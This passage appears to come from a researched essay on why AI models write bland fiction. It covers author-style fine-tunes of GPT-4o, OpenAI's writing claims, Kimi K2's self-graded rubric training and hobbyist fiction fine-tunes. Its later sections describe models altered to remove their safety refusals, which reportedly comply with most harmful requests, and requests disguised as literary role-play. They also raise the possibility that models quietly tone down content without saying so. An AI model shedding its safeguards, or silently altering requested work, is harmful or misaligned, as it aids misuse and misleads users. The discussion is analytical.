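A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the writers. Each had received 15 pairs of excerpts to review. In ten, a judge had preferred an AI excerpt to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had unknowingly preferred an AI excerpt to another person's. One writer was "pretty horrified". Another, who had thought AI could only recycle clichés, now described it as a competent writer that was sometimes funny and understood irony. A third went back to their own work to look for something a model couldn't imitate.

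The writers were reacting to a selection of the AI's wins, so their comments probably make them sound more defeated than the overall results justify. One writer admitted to having looked mainly for readability and worried about having chosen the easier text over the more unusual one. If other experts did the same, some of their votes for the trained copies may reflect the preference for easy reading that general readers showed. Another writer thought AI's homogenizing effect was no different from that of American MFA programmes, which would make the human excerpts a less distinctive standard than they seem.

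Vauhini Vara tried a more personal version of the test by having friends read imitations of her own fiction. Friends who know a writer's work are harder to fool than strangers, but a handful of them is too small a sample to show how often such imitations succeed. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* also cites her reporting for *The New Yorker*, in which accomplished novelists struggled to distinguish imitations by trained models from human writing.

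### Was the assistant's style only a default?

The researchers blame "post-training guardrails" for the safe, polite manner of prompted GPT-4o. If they are right, a small amount of further training undid that effect. Training a copy on one author's books and running it cost between 25 and 276 dollars, with a median of 81. The amount of text made no clear difference. Two books were enough for Tulathimutte, while Haruki Murakami's copy trained on 22. This makes it more likely that post-training changed how GPT-4o writes by default than that it removed the ability to write differently.

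Prompting alone doesn't seem to be enough to undo the effect. The prompted models were given 20 passages by the author and still wrote like assistants. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) likewise found that each model it prompted to imitate authors kept its own characteristic style.

But the training may instead have taught GPT-4o skills it never had. To find out, the researchers would have needed to include a base model in the same comparison. If the base model had written as well as the trained copies, post-training would probably be what made the assistants write worse. If it had written as badly as the assistants, the books must have added something new. GPT-4o's base version isn't public. The researchers tried Llama 3.1, which has a public base version, but dropped it because it followed the long prompts poorly.

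Detector results from other models fill a small part of this gap. In Anand and colleagues' comparison of base and assistant models, the detector GPTZero flagged 84.5 percent of the assistants' texts and 2.9 percent of the base models'. The trained copies of GPT-4o therefore resemble base models in how rarely they are flagged. But GPTZero doesn't measure the quality of prose, and Anand and colleagues had already removed the base models' broken continuations.

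*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison with a base model, although it studies memory rather than style. It measured how much of a published book a model could reproduce in matching runs of at least five words. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced 92 percent, while the assistant version reproduced 10 to 25 percent, depending on the book. After training on Murakami's novels, the assistant version reproduced 50 to 80 percent, even for books by other authors. Post-training had evidently made the books harder to retrieve without erasing them from the model.

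In other models, training on Virginia Woolf's novels brought back about as much memorized text as training on Murakami's, but training on machine-written stories brought back very little. Liu and colleagues suggest that training works best on text that resembles the model's pretraining data, because it reconnects the model with what it had already stored. The ability to write well could return in the same way, but this is only an analogy, because remembering a novel is a different skill from writing one.

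Their method suggests a direct test of literary style. Researchers could train a model on Murakami's books and ask it to imitate Han Kang, using only the standard prompt. If expert readers liked the result nearly as much as the work of a copy trained on Han Kang's books, the training must have mainly removed the assistant's manner. If the model improved only at imitating Murakami, it had mainly learned his style.

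Even a clear result would cover only one of the three complaints about alignment. Each trained copy contributed a single excerpt, so the contest can't show whether a copy would write varied stories. One that gives every narrator Murakami's voice may have a better default voice than ChatGPT, but its narrators would still all sound alike. The contest also didn't test what a model is willing to write about, because the plot came from the summaries.

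### Copying and copyright

Training can restore word-for-word recall, so the researchers checked whether the experts were rewarding sentences copied from the authors' books. Phrases from the author's books made up at most about 10 percent of any trained copy's excerpt, and the excerpt imitating Tulathimutte contained none, so copying can't explain the main result. But the check covered only books by the author being imitated. Liu and colleagues found that after training on Murakami alone, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce passages by more than 30 other authors. Some runs were over 460 words long, though most matches were much shorter, and the counts combine 100 attempts at each passage. A novelist using such a model could still publish someone else's sentences without knowing it.

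American copyright law doesn't protect an author's style, but courts deciding whether copying is fair use consider its effect on the market for the original. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon argue that training a model on one author's books to produce imitations should not count as fair use, and that general-purpose assistants have a stronger claim. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), the judge ruled for Meta but accepted that a flood of competing AI books could count as market harm. He doubted that it would much affect well-known authors, but the contest suggests that it might, at least when readers don't know that AI wrote the imitation. Recall raises a separate problem for developers, because the 2025 rulings in favour of Meta and Anthropic relied partly on a lack of evidence that their models' outputs reproduced the books.

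## What have developers done to train models for literary writing?

Training a copy of GPT-4o on one novelist's books typically costs about $81, but a company that offers all its users the same assistant has to improve the prose of its general model instead. OpenAI has claimed several times to have done this but has published little about how. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, has described its method in some detail.

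### GPT-4.5 and what it cost

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and almost a year later Altman was still using it as the standard that newer models should beat at writing. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* attributes the model's feel for nuance to new alignment techniques, which train a large model on data derived from smaller ones. OpenAI's own testers found the model "warm, intuitive, and natural" and good at helping with creative writing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5*, testers preferred it to GPT-4o for 57 to 63 percent of queries, depending on the comparison. These testers rated answers to queries, so their preferences are weak evidence about short stories.

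GPT-4.5's system card indicates that OpenAI put some effort into aligning the model and was proud of the same warmth that critics dislike in assistants' narrators. This casts doubt on Lambert's description of the model as only lightly fine-tuned, which would fit the theory that less alignment means better prose. GPT-4.5 was also very large, and its size may explain much of its advantage. Gwern Branwen (2025), in *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, suspects that high-end creative work may need large models and warns against false economies.

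The savings would have been considerable. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Willison calculated in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* that OpenAI's cheapest model cost 500 times less for input and 250 times less for output. A novelist might have GPT-4.5 write a 100,000-word novel in 40 chapters, resending the story so far each time. At four tokens to three words, the novel itself would take about 133,000 tokens and cost $20. Resending the story would take about 2.6 million tokens and cost nearly $200. Some novelists would happily pay that, but OpenAI could hardly offer such a model to everyone who uses ChatGPT for free.

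In April 2025, OpenAI told developers that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API on July 14 (OpenAI community forum, 2025). The recommended replacement was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe as a specialized model that excels at coding. One developer replied that GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o in his tests but fell far short of GPT-4.5. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API*, OpenAI had presented GPT-4.5 as an experiment and promised to apply what it learned about creativity and "writing nuance" to later models.

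Lambert wrote that OpenAI shut GPT-4.5 down almost immediately, but that is true only of the version for developers. Paying ChatGPT users could still choose it in their settings in May 2026, and OpenAI retired it there on June 27, in a group of older models with "limited usage". Most people who could have used GPT-4.5 apparently didn't, even though it was the better writer. Their taste may not be the main reason, since few users change the default model.

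### From GPT-5 to GPT-6

In March 2025 Altman announced another model that was "good at creative writing" and shared a 1,172-word story it had written about AI and grief (The Week, *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing*). He wasn't sure how or when OpenAI would release the model, and his post contains no details about how it was trained (quoted in Project Narrative, 2025).

GPT-5 followed in August. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI calls it "our most capable writing collaborator yet" and promises "literary depth and rhythm". Its claim that GPT-5 can more reliably sustain unrhymed iambic pentameter or natural free verse is specific enough to check. Early ChatGPT struggled to write poems that didn't rhyme, so this would be progress. But OpenAI describes the benefit as better help with reports, emails and memos. It gives test scores for mathematics, coding, images and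 health, while its evidence for writing is a set of samples shown beside GPT-4o's.

Journalists who tried GPT-5 disagreed about its fiction. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls it clearly better at creative writing than OpenAI's earlier models. Tom's Guide's *I put ChatGPT-5's creative writing features to the test* reports a "mixed experience" with five prompts, some of which the model only partly followed. Heilig found that GPT-5 rated literary nonsense highly.

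GPT-5 also brought a change in safety training that could affect dark fiction. OpenAI had mainly trained ChatGPT either to comply with a request or to refuse it. The new method, called safe completions, trains the model to give the most helpful answer it safely can, which may be a partial one. This suits a question about virology, where a general answer is useful and a detailed one may be dangerous. In a novel, a partial answer could be a toned-down murder scene. OpenAI says it trains GPT-5 to explain its refusals but doesn't say the same about partial answers, so the writer might not be told. It is an open question whether GPT-5 tones down scenes without saying so more often than earlier models did.

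OpenAI's models then got worse at writing, by the company's own account. At a town hall for developers in January 2026, someone asked about complaints that GPT-5.2's prose was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Sam Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, had "limited bandwidth", and sometimes neglected one area while focusing on another. He hoped later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) adds that the complaints had been coming in for weeks. The complaints were about writing in general, and neither the question nor Altman's answer mentioned fiction.

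OpenAI worked on style in the following months. Its release notes describe a more measured tone in February, fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe" in March, and more readable replies with fewer bullet points in May. These are improvements to a chatbot's replies, and none of the notes mention stories. By GPT-6, OpenAI was emphasizing use at work. *GPT-6 Astra* promotes immediately usable output that matches "your business context and standards".

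### How Kimi K2 graded its own writing

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) explains how Moonshot used reinforcement learning for tasks such as creative writing. No program can check the answers to these tasks, so the model graded its own outputs.

Moonshot first taught K2 to judge answers by including public and in-house collections of people's preferences in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). During reinforcement learning, K2 wrote several answers to each prompt, then acted as the critic and ranked them by comparing pairs against written rubrics. Meanwhile, Moonshot kept training the critic on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that better judgment there would carry over to subjective tasks. That is plausible for judging a badly argued essay, but it's much less obvious that practice at mathematics helps a model recognise a good ghost story, and Moonshot reports no experiment that isolates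 the effect.

The update has a simple form. Let *r*(*y*) be the reward for an answer *y*, *m* the average reward of all the answers to that prompt, *p* the previous version's probability for the answer and *q* the new version's. Training tries to make this as small as possible:

(*r*(*y*) − *m* − *b* × log(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)))²

It reaches zero when *q*(*y*) equals *p*(*y*) × exp((*r*(*y*) − *m*)/*b*), nearly the same formula as in ordinary preference training. Suppose K2 writes four ferry stories with rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. If *b* is 0.5, the best story becomes 2.7 times as likely as before, and the worst becomes 0.37 times as likely.

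Here *p* comes from the previous version of the model, whereas the usual KL penalty refers to the version from before reinforcement learning began. The changes can therefore build up. In this example, the best story gains a factor of 7.4 over the worst in one round, and the gap would grow to about 400 after three rounds if the same two kinds of story came first and last each time. Moonshot also kept training K2 on hand-picked examples so that it wouldn't forget them. These would counteract the build-up if they included varied fiction, but Moonshot doesn't describe them.

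Moonshot tried to make its model explore more options during training. For creative writing and difficult reasoning, it began training at a high temperature and lowered it later. If the model gives an unusual opening word a probability of 1 percent and the usual one 99 percent, a temperature of 2 raises the unusual word to about 9 percent. The critic then scores stories with the unusual opening about nine times as often, so it has more chances to reward them. Moonshot's aim was to find good strategies early and then settle on "stable and high-quality outputs". This may help a model find a better kind of story, but it doesn't stop the model from writing that kind every time. Moonshot's published scores don't measure variety.

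Two other parts of the training may have unintentionally affected K2's fiction. Moonshot wanted concise answers, so it set a maximum length for each type of task and reduced K2's reward for exceeding it. For fiction, this favours stories that finish within the limit. In safety training, an attacking model disguised harmful requests as role-play and "literary narratives", among other things, and a judge checked whether K2 complied. This training is reasonable, because some people do hide dangerous requests in stories, but it could also make a model cautious when a novelist asks for something terrible in good faith.

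### Rubrics for a chatbot

Moonshot's published rubrics for K2 have very little to do with literature. The three core rubrics reward clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective, grounded tone. The first favours short answers without unnecessary detail. Two stricter rules forbid K2 from opening with praise for the user or explaining why its own answer is good. Moonshot's data team wrote further rubrics for particular contexts, which may well include fiction, but the company hasn't published them.

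Moonshot lets K2, as the critic, weigh most rubrics against its own judgment, so it presumably doesn't apply the core rubrics to stories literally. If it did, it would rate the story higher if Ines reached the harbour, learned that the ferry had gone, and went home. Using its own judgment makes the method more flexible but harder to assess, because the preferences that shape the stories are then largely those K2 already had.

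Moonshot acknowledges that the rules may make K2 sound more certain than it should, because they discourage hedging and reward decisive answers. That is a problem when K2 gives advice, but it may help when K2 narrates fiction. Lambert thinks the best writing openly takes a view, and a model that has learned not to qualify every sentence is at least closer to doing that.

*Writer-R1* (2026), a research project, has a model write a new rubric for each request instead of using the same rules for all of them. A judge then scores the text on every item and suggests improvements. A rubric for a ghost story could include dread, and one for a fable could include a clear moral. This would help the judge assess qualities that suit the request, though it could still be wrong about whether the ghost story is frightening.

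### Did it work?

K2 won 85 percent of its comparisons on the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses an AI judge, and 54.5 percent on the test's difficult general prompts. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (Breunig, 2025) notes that K2 led the creative writing leaderboard of EQ-Bench, which also uses an AI judge, at the end of July. K2 came fifth overall in a public ranking based on more than 3,000 blind votes by users, though these covered every kind of request.

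Breunig gives much of the credit to the rubrics. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models when it trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, because a model can learn to exploit them. Breunig argues that a few narrow rules leave less to exploit, and that a rough rubric is better than ignoring quality. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but K2's scores can't confirm it. K2 might have written just as well without the rubrics because of its size, its pretraining text or its hand-picked examples. A model trained to score well with one AI judge also has an advantage when another AI judge marks its work.

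Later Kimi models have kept their reputation for good writing. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models* mentions early praise for the creative writing of K2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers. This is unusual because reasoning models often write worse than others. ndurner reports in *Kimi K3 released* that K3 ranked first on the EQ-Bench leaderboard, comfortably ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot has not disclosed K3's training data or methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether self-grading is still responsible for the quality of its writing.

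K2 would suit a same-family comparison especially well because Moonshot released both the base model and the assistant. If expert readers preferred the base model's stories even though Moonshot tried to reward good writing, the case against post-training would be much stronger. If they preferred the assistant's stories, that would show that post-training can improve fiction when a developer trains for it.

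### Altman and Cowen on the perfect poem

In an October 2025 interview with Sam Altman, the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that any model would write a poem that rates 10 out of 10, because a poem that good may have something that no rubric describes (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). Training on rubrics might even make such a poem harder to write. Cowen did guess that a model would match the median Pablo Neruda poem within a year and reach 8.8 within a few years. Altman expected GPT-6 or GPT-7 to write something like "a real poet's okay poem".

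K2's formula shows how this could happen. If an accomplished poem and a great one both meet every criterion and get the same reward, training does not favour the great one. If the great poem's quality depends on breaking a rule in the rubric, training makes the model less likely to write poems like it. A critic with some freedom to ignore the rubric, like K2's, could still choose the great poem, but only if it can recognise that the poem is better.

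Altman answered that even if nobody at OpenAI can write a 10, people can decide when they have read one, and their decisions may be enough for a model to learn from. Cowen replied that living poets may not be able to judge this either, and that humanity decides collectively, through a slow and slightly mysterious process. Altman thought this process could also provide a signal.

Judging is usually easier than writing, as Altman says, but reinforcement learning requires enormous numbers of quick judgments, and critics and readers can take decades to agree that a poem is great. A developer would have to train a model to predict their verdict, and that model would have to evaluate poems unlike any it had learned from. Even for ordinary short fiction, the best model trained on Reddit votes picked the story that crowd workers preferred only 57 percent of the time.

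Altman also predicted that when a model writes a 10, Cowen won't care, because people care who made a work of art. He compared this to chess, where players still want to beat each other although computers are far better. He may be right about how readers value poems, but that doesn't help a novelist who wants a usable paragraph.

### Do coding and office work set the priorities?

In Interconnects, Lambert argues that AI companies neglect literary prose because there is little money in it. He adds that people will never read most of what AI agents write, and that for most of his own uses a literary masterpiece would be worse than plain text. The best direct evidence for Lambert's argument comes from Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said of GPT-5.2 that the company had chosen to work on other things and that the writing had suffered.

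But Altman described a shortage of attention, not a conflict between coding and writing. Kimi K3 shows that better coding doesn't necessarily make prose worse, at least by automated scores. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that the model came first on a public leaderboard for web development, and it also leads the creative writing leaderboard. Altman said at the town hall that even models built for coding should "write well, too".

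There is demand for writing, which OpenAI lists among ChatGPT's most common uses, along with coding and health. OpenAI's examples are emails, reports and memos, which should be short, clear and free of surprises. A company that improves its model's writing for these customers may make the model's fiction worse. This seems to me a more convincing economic argument than Lambert's, because it explains why fiction can get worse even when a developer works hard on writing.

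Companies that sell only to fiction writers have the opposite incentive. Sudowrite and NovelAI both offer their own fiction models, so the market can evidently support small companies, though it probably couldn't cover the cost of training a leading model from scratch.

Large developers can also go against their users' preferences when they think it matters. OpenAI cut GPT-5's flattering replies from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent in tests designed to provoke flattery, while acknowledging that less flattery can mean less satisfied users. It could presumably reduce consoling endings too. Lambert thinks a serious attempt to train a model for literary writing would mean rebuilding the whole of post-training for a model used only for writing. He considers this affordable, though he doubts that the result would come close to the best human writers within a few years.

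The cost of running a large model counted against GPT-4.5, but it is now a much weaker excuse. K3 costs 3 dollars per million input tokens and 15 dollars per million output tokens. At those prices, the 40-chapter novel would cost about 10 dollars instead of 215, excluding any reasoning tokens.

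## What do community fine-tunes and models without refusals show?

Community fine-tunes are open-weight models that hobbyists have trained further and posted online, usually on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Many are for fiction and role-play, and their makers often started because the big companies' assistants refused to write sex and violence or toned it down. These models suggest that censorship and dull prose are separate problems, though the makers tend to see them as one.

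TheDrummer, who makes the Cydonia models, argues in *Cydonia 24B v4.2.0* that a model limited to a positive outlook also has a limited imagination. TheDrummer trained an earlier version, *Cydonia 24B v2.1*, to "improve prose, foster creativity, and tone down positivity".

Comedy is another reason, besides erotica, to want such models. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), a study of comedians who tried writing with language models, proposes that artists adapt shared models to their own audiences instead of using models aligned for everyone. A joke that works in a late-night club may well be inappropriate for an audience as large and varied as ChatGPT's.

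### What people ask for

Some of the best public evidence of what fiction people ask language models to write comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. The Allen Institute for AI gave people free access to the models in exchange for permission to publish their chats. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) used another model to classify 573,453 of the English conversations and found that 34 percent contained a request for fiction. Of the conversations with such a request, 49 percent involved fan fiction and 27 percent were sexually explicit, with some overlap.

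Two percent of the fiction users accounted for more than 80 percent of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell to 7.1 percent. The most prolific user began nearly the same story about Natsuki, a character from *Doki Doki Literature Club*, thousands of times, which may be why Natsuki was so common in Olmo 3's role-play data.

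WildChat's users aren't representative of ChatGPT users. The site required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to test the models' limits. But romance is also popular on Character.AI, where about 63 percent of nearly 1,500 popular chatbots offered romantic or intimate role-play, according to NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*.

These readers may not want the prose that literary critics want. One WildChat user asked for a scene in which two heroes of the game *Persona 4* turn out to be evil, and listed traits such as "sadistic", "manipulative" and "arrogant". GPT-4 complied and had the pair walk into a food court arm in arm, "smiling wickedly", and announce what a great couple they make. This is no subtler than the shouting fairy queen in Yi and colleagues' villain test, but Gupta and colleagues think it suited the request. They argue that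 predictability isn't always a fault in genres like erotica, and that researchers should judge a story by what the user asked for. A model could therefore become popular with these readers just because it doesn't refuse their requests.

### Old novels and merged models

Some hobbyists fine-tune models mainly to improve their prose. One method uses DPO, a form of the preference training that many critics blame for bland prose, but takes the preferred text in each pair from a public-domain novel and the rejected text from a language model. For *Inkling-Gutenberg-DPO-LoRA*, nbeerbower used 3,719 such pairs to train an add-on for Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters.

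By the end of the run, the model favoured the novelist in every pair, up from about half. Vocabulary alone is often enough to tell a Victorian novel from a chatbot's story, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. nbeerbower reports no readers' verdicts on the stories and advises users to check how well the model writes modern prose.

*Kadenz DPO*, a dataset on Hugging Face, seems to set a harder task. One prompt contains the passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which the Bennets question Mr. Bennet about Mr. Bingley, with an instruction to continue it in exactly the same style. The preferred answer is Austen's own continuation. The dataset lists between 2 and 14 edits for each pair, so the rejected answer is apparently Austen's text with a few changes. Old-fashioned vocabulary would do little to distinguish the two, though a model might learn only to spot the edits.

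Other makers merge models, combining the parameters of several that share an ancestor. *Darkest-muse-v1* combines three descendants of Google's Gemma 2 9B. Two of them, Quill and Delirium, were trained on extracts from 629 public-domain novels. Quill writes in a plain, spare style. Delirium was accidentally overtrained, and it writes sentences like "The chrome-plated grin of the goddamn moon hung fat and greasy". The third, Ataraxy, is an all-round fiction model that is itself a merge.

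Sam Paech, who made Darkest Muse and also worked on Antislop, says the model has lost much of its positivity bias and its "slop", the hobbyists' word for stock AI phrasing. His sample stories only partly support this. One, about survivors in New Zealand, is grim. Children choke to death, and a robed cult takes people's blood. But it ends with a singing bird and a smell of green that "smelled like a promise", partly because the prompt had asked for triumphs as well as challenges. In another story, about a gladiator's morning, dust motes appear three times. A user on Hugging Face called the model "very strong in slop".

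Merging can also make a model less consistent. The maker of *Novelist-Eclipse*, a newer merge that includes a model trained on old novels, found the first version inconsistent and added two "smart models" to make it more consistent.

### Removing refusals without improving the prose

Some people go further and alter a model's parameters so it no longer refuses requests. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, reports more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face altered by one such method, up from about 600 in 2024. If whatever makes a model refuse also makes it write blandly, these models should write better than the originals.

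The most useful example is *gemma4-26b-fiction-bf16*, a fine-tune by the hobbyist electroglyph. It started from a version of Google's Gemma 4 whose refusals had already been removed, and was trained on about 250,000 examples drawn mostly from 700 favourite books. The hobbyist published stories written before and after this training, calls both models "sloppy as hell", and had expected a bigger difference between them.

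Both models wrote about a detective at a crime scene in the style of William Gibson, and neither held back on gore. Before it was fine-tuned on the books, the model described a cable hanging from the victim's neck like entrails. It also wrote that the rain "didn't fall; it drifted", that the body "wasn't just a corpse; it was a hardware failure", and "This wasn't a robbery. This was a harvest." It took a line about a dead television channel almost word for word from the opening of Gibson's *Neuromancer*. In its plan for the story, it named the detective Elias Thorne.

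After training on the books, the model named its detective Vance and wrote that the rain "didn't so much fall as hang in the air". Vance looks at a wound and mutters, "Too clean," although the narrator has just called it messy and violent.

These are single samples, and electroglyph didn't include the original Gemma, so removing the refusals might have improved the prose a little. But it didn't get rid of the stock phrasing.

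The small effect of training on 700 books is more surprising, because training GPT-4o on a single author's books was enough to win over expert readers. The difference may be that this model had hundreds of voices to learn, while each copy of GPT-4o had only one. The instruction-following examples that electroglyph mixed in may also have reinforced the assistant's habits.

A fine-tune can also become better at writing but less permissive, at least in its maker's opinion. In the notes for *Cydonia 24B v4.3*, TheDrummer promises "much better roleplay" but warns that the new version "might refuse/be more positive".

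Other makers treat refusals and prose quality separately. ConicCat lists less slop and fewer "soft" refusals as distinct features of *Gemma4-GarnetV2-31B*, a model trained mainly on fantasy and science fiction. A soft refusal is presumably a story that quietly avoids what the user asked for. According to a Hugging Face post, the maker of GemStrike started with a model without refusals, then trained it on human writing to make it sound more human. The maker evidently didn't think removing refusals was enough.

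### What the leaderboards measure

Much of the evidence for these models is praise from people who already like them. In *Cydonia-24B-v4.3*, TheDrummer quotes a fan who says "nothing has beaten it yet". People who tried the model and gave up on it are less likely to have commented.

Makers also cite EQ-Bench's AI-judged creative writing scores. *Gemma 2 Ataraxy 9B*, a small merged model, once ranked first, which surprised even its maker. Darkest Muse also scored near the top, but its maker, Paech, created EQ-Bench and so knew the test better than other makers did. Surge AI, which has a financial interest because it sells human ratings, criticizes the leaderboard for relying on a grader based on Claude 3.7. EQ-Bench's *Sample Outputs* now lists GLM-5.3 as the judge, so old and new scores may not be comparable.

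Novelcrafter's *NC Bench*, from a company that makes writing software, uses fixed rules instead of AI judges. Novelcrafter (2026) counts things like how many sentences start with their subject and how varied the dialogue tags are. These are its scores, in percent, for two of TheDrummer's models and the Mistral models they came from. The figures for variety are from *Prose Variety* and those for avoiding stock AI phrasing from *AI-isms*:

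| Model | Prose variety | Avoiding AI-isms | Creative writing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 47.9 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| Cydonia 24B V4.1 | 78.4 | – | 74.2 | 75.1 |
| Mistral NeMo | 60.0 | 73.0 | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| Rocinante 12B | 79.5 | 82.0 | 81.9 | 54.5 |

Both fine-tunes gained a great deal of variety and lost some general ability. Cydonia rose from 154th to 8th of 155 models for variety. Some of that gain may come from the sampling temperature, which Novelcrafter doesn't give for the Mistral models or the fine-tunes. Three versions of GPT-4o were tested at temperatures of 0 and 1, and they score 10 to 14 points higher for variety at 1. Temperature hardly affected how well GPT-4o avoided AI-isms, so it is less likely to explain Rocinante's nine-point gain on that measure.

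Even a real gain in quality wouldn't show that removing refusals caused it. OpenRouter's *Cydonia 24B V4.1* (2025) describes that model as both "uncensored" and made for creative writing, so its training may have changed its refusals and its prose at once. Among ordinary assistants, permissiveness has no obvious relationship to style. Grok 4, which has a reputation for few restrictions, came 90th for variety and 80th of 118 for avoiding AI-isms. GPT-5 came second for avoiding AI-isms despite the complaints about its nonsense, which counting rules are unlikely to detect.

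Tests made for uncensored models are no better at separating a model's intelligence from its lack of censorship. *The LLM Creativity benchmark* (2024) had 24 questions, half of them explicit, and one person rated all the answers. The UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence) leaderboard mostly tests models on subjects they tend to refuse to discuss. In *Intelligent vs Uncensored*, a user called Animus777 asked the leaderboard's maker whether a high rank meant that a model was smarter or just less censored. The maker replied that it was hard to measure one without the other affecting the score.

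A better test would use four versions of one model: the original, one without refusals, one trained on novels, and one with both changes. Each would get the same prompts, some for ordinary stories and some for dark ones. Readers who didn't know which version wrote each story would judge whether it contained what the prompt asked for and, separately, how well written it was.

### What this says about the cause

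If a model can lose its refusals and keep its style, rules about content aren't the only thing limiting its writing. Refusing is a fairly narrow behaviour, so removing it leaves nearly everything else the model learned from example answers and raters, including the names and sentence patterns it uses most. This fits the experiments on Olmo, where supervised fine-tuning and preference training made stories more alike even when the prompts contained little that the model would refuse.

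A model without refusals will probably write a scene in which the man in the ticket booth cheats Ines out of her house. It may still have him snarl and bang on the counter, because removing refusals doesn't teach a model to write a convincing swindler.

This doesn't fully rule out safety training as a cause. Safety data includes example answers, and a model could learn a gentle manner from them as well as a habit of refusing. Removing the refusals might undo only the habit. Hamilton and Mimno's guess that alignment steers models towards lighthouse keepers could therefore still be right. Someone could begin to test it by generating several thousand stories with the original Gemma and several thousand with the version without refusals, then comparing how often lighthouses appear.

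### The cost of removing refusals

A model that has lost its refusals will help with far more than fiction. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 repositories of modified models and tested 20 of the models on unsafe requests, including requests for election disinformation and help with crimes. The modified models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests on average, against 19.2 percent for unmodified models. Some smaller models complied as readily as much larger ones, so misuse doesn't require an expensive computer. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) studies how criminals use such models.

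Most novelists would gain little from a model without refusals, since the assistants in the StoryScope study refused hardly any story requests. Writers of explicit erotica would gain more, but a developer could let a model write sex between adult characters and still have it refuse to help with a real fraud.

Someone who only wants better prose has even less reason to remove a model's refusals, because training on novels targets the style directly. nbeerbower describes the Inkling add-on as a change of style, not of safety, but doesn't report whether Inkling refuses dangerous requests as reliably after that training.
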